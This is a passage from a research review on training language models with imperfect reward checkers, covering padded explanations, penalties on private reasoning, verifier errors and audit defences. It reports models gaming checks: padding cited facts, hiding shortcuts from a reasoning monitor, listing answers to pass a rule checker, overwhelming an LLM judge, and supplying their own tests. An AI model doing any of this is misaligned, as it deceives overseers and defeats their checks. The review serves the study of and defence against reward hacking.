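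A model in the study learned to write explanations like this. When the rules blocked one email, the model's explanation cited the user's role, missing login, read-only access and earlier violations; the email tool; the public destination; and the presence of both personal data and passwords. The decision depended on only three of these eight facts. Precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and recall was 1, so the exact reward was 0.75/1.375 = 0.55, whereas the sufficiency check gave the explanation 1.00.

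The prompt in these experiments contained the rules and the decision, and the model only had to explain the decision in two to four sentences. The exact reward therefore measures whether the explanation gives the reasons that settle the case under the rules, not whether a model that makes its own decisions would report its own reasons.

Training on the exact reward worked well. Arunkumar and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate a stronger model's explanations, and trained it on cases from 12 sets of rules, with eight rollouts per step. On 96 cases from four unfamiliar sets of rules, its average score rose from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, a mean of 0.871. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two runs differed considerably, but both finished well above the starting point. Earlier work by Arunkumar had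 found that prompting alone gave a precision of about 0.50 to 0.54, whether the model had 14 billion parameters or was among the most capable available. Larger models apparently don't learn to select relevant reasons unless their training rewards it.

### Training on imperfect checks of the reasons

Developers seldom have an exact check, so the researchers also trained the same model against seven imperfect ones. The exact check scored every rollout without affecting training, which let the researchers compare the reward the model received with the correct reward. Where the table gives two figures, they come from separate runs, except for the random errors, where they come from different error rates.

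| Check used in training | Its fault | Steps without signal, out of 150 | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | ignores the reasons | 137 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | ignores irrelevant reasons | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | ignores irrelevant reasons | 75 | 0.692 |
| Random errors (5%, 30%) | misreads which facts the explanation cites | 0, 0 | 0.821, 0.641 |
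| Coarse categories | confuses similar facts | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | one rule is missing | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as reader | may misread the explanation | 26 | 0.865 |

Before training, the researchers audited the checks by running them on pairs of prepared explanations and measuring how often the worse one scored higher, counting a tie as half an error. The decision-only check had an error rate of 50.4%, about the same as chance. In training, nearly all rollouts named the right decision, so they scored the same and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The check stopped helping this early partly because the prompt revealed the decision. A model that had to reach its own decisions would get them wrong more often and learn from the check for longer, but it still wouldn't learn which reasons to give.

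The sufficiency check did more harm. At the end of the first run, the score under this check was 0.940 on the test cases, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Adding a fact to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the safest strategy is to cite as many facts as possible. The average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but fell when the exact reward was used. The explanations contained more facts but fewer words, so a developer who monitored only their length would not have noticed the extra citations. The recall-only check had the same effect, with a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

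Random errors did more damage when they were more common. When the check misread 5% of the facts, the model finished at 0.821, close to the result with the exact reward. At 30%, it finished at 0.641, below its starting score and about as low as with the sufficiency check.

Confused categories and outdated rules did little damage. GRPO learns from the ranking of rollouts within a group, and a check with either fault still ranked most explanations correctly, even when its scores were too low. Outdated rules aren't always safe, though. Removing the most influential rule from one set changed 10.1% of its decisions, and a model rewarded for those decisions would learn the wrong ones. In this experiment, the model only had to explain the current rules, which were in the prompt.

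The result for the language-model reader is encouraging but comes from a single run. A small Claude model identified which facts each explanation cited, and a program did the rest of the scoring. In the audit, this method favored the worse explanation 9% of the time, and the model trained with it did as well as those trained on the exact reward. Identifying cited facts is a much narrower task than judging a whole medical answer, where Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak grader gave more and more false credit as training went on.

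### Replication and real access policies

Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiments with different software, a second model family (Phi-3.5-mini) and several other changes, and padding appeared again. In all ten comparisons, the model trained on the sufficiency check had a lower true score than the one trained on the exact reward, and in seven the gap exceeded two standard errors.

The size of the gap did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested whether the number of trained parameters, numerical precision or the length of training explained the difference, and none did. The model's initial ability mattered in one test, where starting Phi from a better-trained version increased the gap from 0.017 to 0.087. A model may need some skill at explaining before it can exploit the check.

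For the same amount of misranking, checks that overrated explanations also did more damage than checks that underrated them, by a factor of 2.3 in the original runs and 3.2 in the replication, though the 95% interval for the replication is wide, from 1.0 to 10.5. Developers choosing between a lenient check and a strict one therefore have some reason to prefer the strict one, but how much it would help is not yet known.

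The study also tested its models on real access policies for cloud software and other services. The two models trained on the exact reward did not measurably improve on the untrained model, scoring 0.740 and 0.745 on 80 cases compared with its 0.728. The model that had learned to pad scored highest, at 0.779. It cited nearly every fact, so its recall was 0.965, and its precision of 0.702 was about the same as the untrained model's.

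This is a concern for the exact reward, because the winning score is the same F1 formula. On these policies, many of the available facts belong to some minimal set, so citing everything lowers precision only slightly, and training on the formula might encourage padding here too. A developer could track precision separately or give it more weight.

No model trained in the experiments had more than 4 billion parameters, and the rules had precise conditions and a manageable number of possible cases. Few privacy norms are like those rules. A program can't list every situation in which a hospital might share a record, or vary "legitimate interest" the way it varies a login status.

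### Reasons in law, medicine and ethics

One way to extend exact checks is to translate the law into a formal language. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a reward based on a proof kernel, a small program that checks each step of a formal derivation separately. The model could therefore earn partial credit without people having to label the steps. The kernel can establish that a conclusion follows from the formalized statute, but not that the formalization means the same as the statute. NOMOS's reversed billing rule was valid even though it forbade payment requests exactly when they were appropriate. This is why the proposal starts from expert-written formalizations, each paired with the original text.

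When the law has not been formalized, developers usually have a grader judge the reasons. In *Unilaw-R1* (2025), a grader checks whether a legal answer applies rules to facts logically, and whether the article numbers and content it cites match the official texts. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a more specific reward for the connection between law and conclusion. An answer scores 1 if the cited statutes directly support its conclusion, 0.5 if they might support it, and 0 if they are irrelevant or contradict it.

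*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* also tried a reward for citing real statutes, and ordinary GRPO training led to reward hacking. The model trained this way earned a higher authenticity reward than one trained with the paper's own method, which applies the reward on a different schedule, but it did worse on the legal task. A real statute can be irrelevant to the case, so authenticity works better as a minimum requirement than as something to maximize.

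Moral reasoning has no statutes to cite, so a grader needs another standard. *MoReBench* (2025) uses expert rubrics, with 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. Each criterion tests one aspect of an answer. Some require the answer to identify a particular consideration, and others require it to justify how competing considerations fit together. The second kind offers some protection against padding, because an answer can't satisfy it by listing every consideration.

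*FaithMed* (2026) scores each step of a model's medical reasoning. A grader judges the step against the rubric criteria that apply to it, and training compares it with other steps the model took when it had similar evidence. If the model ignores a study it has just retrieved, that step can get a low score even if the model still guesses the right treatment.

These rewards all depend on text in which a model gives its reasons. If that text is an explanation for a reader, the main risk is that a bad explanation gets a high score. Developers also use a model's private reasoning to find out what it is doing, and they risk losing that information if the rewards are applied to that reasoning.

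### Penalizing private reasoning

Models often write down what they are about to do, even when they should not do it. The clinic's assistant might write that the consent form is missing but it will send the record anyway because the insurer keeps asking. A monitor that reads this text can catch the problem even if the final message looks harmless. Developers could then turn the monitor's verdict into a penalty, so that training removes such thoughts.

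The trouble is that a model can avoid the penalty in two ways. Suppose a coding model earns one point if its program passes the tests, and loses the point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as writing code that works only on those tests. Four rollouts might score as follows:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Proper solution | 1 | +1 |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | −1 |
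| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0 | −1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +1 |

Training would reinforce the unmentioned shortcut as much as the proper solution. If the task is so hard that proper solutions are rare, most of the positive updates will reinforce taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning of a model other than Argon (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small existing run that did not contribute to any production model.

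During that run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only those terms would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

These figures measure different things, and the 61% is easy to misread. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 silently and 89 openly. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate as the features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by about a tenth. The model still disclosed most of its shortcuts in its reasoning, but the vocabulary had become a much less reliable indicator of how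 many it took.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the thoughts hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence about the rise in shortcuts, since models can also learn more shortcuts from an ordinary outcome reward. Both findings come from one small run, but they agree with earlier work. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) observed obfuscation when training strongly pressured a model to satisfy another model that read its explanations.

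Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The argument for this policy holds even if penalties sometimes work. With a penalty in place, a monitor finds fewer violations whether the model has stopped committing them or only stopped mentioning them, so the developer can no longer tell which has happened.

Reasoning can become less informative even when developers put no direct pressure on it. According to the commentary *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found that monitoring the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially less effective than with the earlier Sol, and said that direct pressure on the reasoning was not the cause. Astra can do more without writing any reasoning and has more control over what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro also has unusually strong control over its reasoning, but nobody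 knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Developers therefore need to keep testing how much the reasoning reveals, for example by counting how often it mentions shortcuts they have found by other means.

### Rewarding conduct and explanations without scoring private reasoning

Developers can reward the steps leading to an outcome without grading any reasoning. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, did this for three puzzle games. At each turn the model wrote four responses, each with its own reasoning and a move. A program that can solve the game scored only the moves, giving +1 to those it would choose, 0 to other legal moves and −1 to illegal ones.

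The same scheme would suit the support agent that needs a supervisor's approval for late refunds. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 40 days after delivery, and the agent generates four candidate actions. Two look up the approval and score 1 each, one looks up the delivery date again and scores 0, and one issues the refund immediately and scores −1. The average is 0.25, so each approval lookup is 0.75 above average, the delivery date lookup is 0.25 below, and the refund is 1.25 below. The agent learns to look for approval before issuing a refund, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

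In the games, these rewards led to much better play than GRPO with a reward for winning. The trained model solved 80.6% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 29.0% for GRPO, and 28.4% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban, compared with 12.2%. The finer rewards may not account for all of the improvement. The program also chose which of the four moves to play during training, so the model saw more promising positions, and the two methods used different amounts of computing.

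The method also needs a program that can identify the right next action, and few workplaces have one. Yuan and colleagues instead used an expert language model's choices as the reference on the simulated customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. This did better than the outcome reward on tasks left out of training. For norms, the reference model would need to interpret the written policy accurately, since any misreading would reward the wrong action.

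Scoring only actions still affects the model's reasoning, because training makes the reasoning that comes before good actions more likely too. But the score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions a bad intention, so the model isn't rewarded for leaving it out.

An explanation is a better target for a reward than private reasoning because explaining is part of the model's conduct. If the clinic's written policy requires the assistant to tell insurers why it declined, a wrong or padded explanation breaks the norm, and a reward that ignores the explanation leaves out part of the assistant's job. The grader can read the case and the final reply without seeing the private reasoning, as in the reinforcement-learning stage of deliberative alignment. Training on explanations may still affect the private reasoning indirectly, because the same model writes both, and developers should check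 for this too.

Developers can then use the private reasoning to find faults in the reward. Suppose the assistant's explanations always cite a missing consent form, but its reasoning shows that it declines every request from an insurer. Penalizing that thought would teach the assistant to stop writing it. Developers could instead add requests from insurers that do come with a signed form, so that the assistant loses reward when it wrongly declines them. Even then, if developers keep changing the training until the monitor finds nothing, they may select a model whose reasoning is merely uninformative.

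The two aims conflict when the reasoning itself can break a norm. SAVeR², for instance, rewards outputs whose reasoning and answer are both free of harmful content. This makes sense if users can read the reasoning, because dangerous instructions or a patient's diagnosis do the same damage there as in the answer. A company that runs the model on its own servers can hide or filter the reasoning before display and keep the original for its monitors. This is impossible for a model that anyone can download, because whoever runs it can read everything it writes. A developer may reasonably train such a model to keep harmful content out of its reasoning, but should then rely much less on that reasoning as evidence of how the model makes decisions.

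## Faulty checkers and reward hacking

A checker that makes a few mistakes shifts a test score only slightly. In training it can do much more harm, because the model learns to produce whatever the checker rewards. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern. This led to the padded explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues studied, the false rubric credit from weak graders, and the agents that broke no rules because they stopped acting.

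### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards. The proxy is the reward that training uses, and the true reward measures what the developer wants. Let J be the average reward that a way of behaving earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are behaviors A and B for which

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

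Moving from A to B then raises the measured reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning those two rooms is truly worth twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. This proxy leaves out the kitchen, but the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

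Such safe proxies disappear once an agent can act at random. Suppose three behaviors are truly worth 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy gives them 0, 2 and 3. Both rewards rank them in the same order. But an agent that tosses a coin between the worst and the best earns 1.5 on average under either reward. That beats the middle behavior on the true reward and loses to it on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an agent can choose any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviors exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For a finite list of behaviors, other unhackable proxies exist. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this second theorem: the behaviors' visit counts, which record how often each one takes each action, must not all lie on one line.)

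Nearly every checker for a norm is hackable by this standard, but this means only that the measured reward could rise while the true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues leave open when a hackable proxy is safe enough to use if training is limited. The answer depends on the kind of mistake the checker makes.

### Kinds of error

The false-acceptance rate is the share of violating outputs that the checker rewards, and the false-rejection rate is the share of compliant outputs that it doesn't. A common summary is Youden's index,

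J = 1 − (false-acceptance rate) − (false-rejection rate)

which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that tosses a coin. (This J has nothing to do with the average rewards above.)

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes random checker errors from systematic ones. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct, while that of a systematic error depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, so the checker's error rates can change during training even though the checker stays the same.

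Real checkers often accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies and found that programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these used an unexpected language, format or notation. Graders mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On one mathematics test, a grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and some graders will approve a response consisting only of a colon.

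### A checker with one blind spot

Suppose an insurer asks the clinic's assistant for a patient's record without consent. A keyword checker wrongly rejects a random 10% of the replies that properly decline and accepts the rest. It rejects every reply that states the diagnosis openly but accepts every reply that paraphrases it. At the start of training, 50% of replies properly decline, 48% state the diagnosis openly and 2% paraphrase it.

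The average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.47. Compliant replies score 0.43 above this average, and paraphrased leaks score 0.53 above it. At first, training makes both more common and open leaks less common. Once the open leaks are gone, the average is about 0.9. Compliant replies then score roughly the average, so training stops reinforcing them, while each paraphrased leak still scores about 0.1 above it.

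How far this goes depends on how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, restate a known result for training with a KL penalty of weight β. At the optimum, the probability of an answer with average reward r is proportional to

(its starting probability) × e^(r/β)

For the clinic, this gives:

| KL weight β | Complies | Paraphrased leak | Open leak | Average reward | Replies the checker misjudges |
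|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 48% | 0.47 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% | 0.90 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 23% | 0% | 0.92 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 86% | 0% | 0.99 | 87% |

Compliance rises and then collapses, while the average reward keeps rising. With a weight of 0.001, like DeepSeek's, the optimum would consist almost entirely of paraphrased leaks, though real training rarely gets that far.

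A developer who measured the checker before training would find a false-acceptance rate of 4% (2 of every 50 violations) and a false-rejection rate of 10%. A second checker could accept each violation with a 4% chance and have the same average error rates, so those rates cannot distinguish the two. With the second checker, each violation earns 0.04 on average and each compliant reply earns 0.9, so with β at 0.05 nearly 100% of replies would comply.

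The paraphrase has an advantage here because the checker wrongly rejects 10% of compliant replies. If those rejections were systematic, for example because the checker rejected any reply containing a particular phrase, the model could stop using the phrase and compliant replies would earn 1 as well. Under the formula, the ratio would then stay at the original 25 compliant replies to each paraphrased leak, though in practice it can still change.

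### When the share of hacks grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the conditions for a checker that never rejects a correct answer. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks, so that the model is correct with probability p(1 − q). Correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

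p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

Correctness falls when the loss from more hacks among accepted answers exceeds the gain from higher acceptance. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% but the share of accepted answers that are hacks rises from 20% to 40%, correctness falls from 48% to 42%.

Their second condition concerns what makes q grow. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. The share of hacks grows if

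(h − g)·(g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive if whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. At the clinic, training the assistant to avoid medical terms would reduce open leaks but might encourage paraphrased leaks even more than proper refusals. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because hacks contribute more to the update when the model produces more of them. In a small simulation, a model that started with hacks as 10% of its accepted answers became more correct during training. One that started at 30% improved and then declined, and one that started at 50% declined throughout.

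Moya and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits of the result, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first trained the model to hack 30% of the time, so the experiment shows how hacks can take over once they are common, but not how often they become common on their own.

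Their proofs about monitoring matter more for developers. Suppose a developer records every prompt, output, reward and update during training. That record would be identical whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were hacks, because correctness affects training only through the checker. So no analysis of the record alone can reliably detect hacks, or be guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. Doing either requires other information about which outputs are correct.

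### Evidence that training tolerates errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs on 374 problems, each with three tests, and corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed all the results for a group of rollouts with a fixed probability and otherwise left them alone. They then tested the model on 90 other problems with accurate tests. When trained without errors, it scored 89.0%. The score stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was 2.0 points lower than without errors at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The smaller differences are less than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

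The arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At a 20% error rate, the average update is 0.6 times its normal size and still points in the right direction. At 50%, it is zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly concludes, for random errors in general, that the model learns more slowly as Youden's index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) falls towards 0, learns nothing at 0, and gets worse below 0.

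Errors in individual rollouts did more damage than errors that reversed whole groups, because they scramble the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues corrupted 10% of individual results, the best score fell by 3.6 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.9 when they reversed 10% of groups. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

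Plesner and colleagues corrupted their tests with new random errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no consistent error to exploit. They also tried replacing the tests with a grader that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the model's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, its score peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the grader's reward kept rising, which is what reward hacking would look like. They did only one run with each grader.

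### Evidence of plateaus and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors on long sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program always knows the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, whose accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% under a perfect checker, and then planted one fault at a time:

| Planted fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Mostly delay |
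| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay |
| Rejects every answer in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

False rejections mostly just slowed training, because the models found ways around them. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify its answers. Either habit would be a nuisance in a real product, but both models went on to learn arithmetic.

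False acceptances were worse. When the checker accepted roughly right answers, nearly every rollout earned the full reward by about step 50, so the models had little left to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because the models also learned a way of answering that went with each word. With "Certainly", the model opened its answer with the word and then mostly worked out the sum properly. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

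Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take the outputs that contain the trigger, compute the advantage each would have had under a perfect checker, and average the results. A positive average means the trigger tends to accompany good answers. Common triggers led to collapse when the average was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average usually disappeared, because the model learned to answer correctly before it discovered them.

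The harm from a fault in a privacy checker could depend on how the assistant usually behaves. Suppose the checker approves any reply that mentions a signed consent form. Rewarding the mention does limited harm if the assistant usually finds the form first, but it trains the assistant to lie about consent if the assistant usually makes the form up.

In another test, the checker accepted roughly right answers that were too high or ones that were too low, but not both. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so it made fewer mistakes at the start. But the models did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the errors now pushed them consistently in one direction.

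### Why both findings can be right

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Plesner and colleagues mostly tested errors that the model could not learn to cause, while Egashira and colleagues planted errors that it could. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the wider literature that the most important factor is whether the model can find and reproduce an error.

Some false acceptances do little harm even though they depend on the output. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared ordinary programming tests, which accept some wrong programs, with stricter ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the ordinary tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and that the false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps.

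Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. The checker's false-acceptance rate stayed the same because it always accepted one wrong answer per problem.

Before training, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%, and the model's true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, wrong answers ended at 16% of those accepted, and true accuracy at 84.0%. That small rise over 13% could be due to chance, since the ten runs varied widely, but a higher learning rate produced a large rise in all ten.

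The effect arises because one set of parameters handles every problem. If the checker accepts "77" for a single problem, the model loses reward whenever it writes "77" for any of the other 63, and these losses make that answer less likely on every problem. If the checker accepts "77" for all 64, the model never loses reward for writing it. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

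The experiment used a tiny model on an artificial task, and the researchers present their explanation of the conflicting studies as a hypothesis. If this explanation holds for larger models, developers should first repair the errors that recur across prompts. In the experiment, the model's accuracy differed by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Lan's keyword checker has both recurring errors and errors confined to one prompt. A faulty keyword list for one hotel booking affects only that prompt, whereas the checker's inability to recognize paraphrases affects every prompt in the collection, so a model can exploit it in the same way on all of them.

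### Passing the check without finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortcut in widely used models. Each of their 1,000 puzzles described several trains and stated which were heading east. The model had to write a logical rule that explained the pattern, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applied the rule to the same trains and accepted it if it labelled every train correctly.

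A model can pass this check by listing the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on. To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues gave all the trains and cars new names and applied the model's rule again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted a shortcut whenever an answer passed the first check and failed the second. The table gives results for the 250 hardest puzzles:

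| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder and as GPT-5 mini spent longer reasoning. Some were disguised, such as an answer from GPT-5 that looked like a general rule but had conditions that named individual cars.

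Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models trained without it used any. This comparison only partly supports their claim, because two OLMo models trained with RLVR also used none, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1 is better evidence, because it had the same training as OLMo-3 32B plus more RLVR, and it took 13 shortcuts across all the puzzles.

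The strongest evidence is a direct experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the check on renamed trains. For the copy trained with the original checker, the rewards under the two checks moved together until about step 250. After that, the reward from the original checker kept climbing while the reward from the renamed-train check levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with the renamed-train check, the gap stayed near zero.

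The parallel for norms is closest when a model has to infer a rule from decided cases. If a model writes a disclosure rule for a clinic and the checker applies it only to cases the model has read, a list of those patients' names would pass. A developer can apply the same idea to individual verdicts by changing the names, account numbers and order of the facts in a case, and rewarding the model only if its verdict stays the same.

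Renaming doesn't expose every shortcut. A model that refuses all insurers gives the same verdict whatever the insurer's name is, and so does one that recognizes prohibited GDPR cases because they resemble court records. To catch these shortcuts, the developer also needs pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the patient signed the form, and should therefore get different verdicts. Someone has to decide which facts are decisive. Names are irrelevant by design in the train puzzles, but a patient's age or country may matter under a privacy law.

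### Testing the checker before training

Gupta and Joshi found no defence shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of their studies had tested a defence against false acceptances that a model could exploit during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Developers therefore have to combine methods that miss different errors.

One is fuzzing, a standard technique for finding software bugs by feeding a program large numbers of misleading inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers and ran each one through a lenient checker and a strict one. Any answer that only the lenient checker accepted pointed to a possible exploit. For tool calls, the lenient checker just looked for the required fields, so a call to the wrong tool or with the wrong recipient could pass. Ray added one test at a time and counted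 how many of 500 wrong calls still got through:

| Test added | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields present | 437 |
| Right tool | 374 |
| Right argument values | 187 |
| No unexpected fields | 124 |
| No repeated fields | 62 |
| Nothing besides the call itself | 0 |

A simple search that used only the rewards as feedback found an exploit in the lenient checker within two attempts in 98 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all 100. A model that samples thousands of rollouts would have many more chances to find one.

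The final zero means only that the strict checker caught the wrong calls Ray thought to generate. The set contained no correct calls, so it could not show whether the strict checker would reject any. If both checkers share a mistake about the norm, such as a missing exception for refunds a supervisor has approved, comparing them won't reveal it.

Models also find exploits that nobody planned for. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which the agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complicated code. This overwhelmed the language model judging part of each call, so it accepted wrong answers. Adding a check on output style stopped the exploit. *Gaia2* also tests its checker with altered versions of correct actions. Some alterations keep the action correct and others make it wrong, so the test can reveal both false rejections and false acceptances.

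Another way to find false rejections is to replay the untrained model's rollouts through the checker, as Yu recommends. For the AgentDojo rules, this exposed faults on one banking task, one travel task and three office tasks. Of 71 training rollouts that completed their task but appeared to break a rule, 26 had not broken one.

Replay takes little compute because the rollouts already exist, but it depends on knowing which actions each task requires. It doesn't detect violations that the checker accepts. It also misses wrong refusals of actions that the untrained model never attempts, and the model may start attempting some of those during training.

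### Second checks and audits during training

Many tasks have a more accurate check that is too expensive to use on every rollout, such as a complete set of tests or a lawyer's opinion. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. One accurate step in ten rescued most of the runs that had plateaued, while runs that had collapsed needed one in two. Even then, most models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

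Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to choose which rollouts to check when an accurate check is too resource-intensive to run on all of them. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own testing function, starting from a version that cheated in about a quarter of rollouts. The accurate check was the full tests, which they could run on only a third of the rollouts that passed a less accurate initial check.

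They checked the groups with the fewest passes first. A hack gets a larger advantage when few other rollouts in its group pass: almost 4 if it is the only pass among 16, and about 0.6 if 12 of the 16 pass. Catching a hack in a group with few passes therefore prevents a much larger update toward cheating. With this method, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Late in training, it was still at 36% to 52% when they checked random groups and 46% to 56% when they checked random individual rollouts, although both methods used about twice as many checks.

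The penalty for a caught hack mattered as much as the choice of which groups to check. An honest failure earned 0.5 and a pass earned 3.5. If a caught hack also earned 0.5, a group with only hacks and failures would have equal rewards, and the model would learn nothing from it. The researchers instead gave caught hacks −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it, so training pushed the model away from hacking instead of toward it. When they used 0.5, checking the groups with the fewest passes was no better than checking random groups.

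Neither penalty helps once every rollout in a group uses the same hack, because all the rewards are still equal after the check. Developers therefore need to catch a hack while the model still sometimes responds without using it.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing accepted answers to find hacks. They compute which change to the model would make the discovered hacks less likely, remove any part of that change that would slow the rise in acceptance, and add the rest to the normal update. In their digit task, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%.

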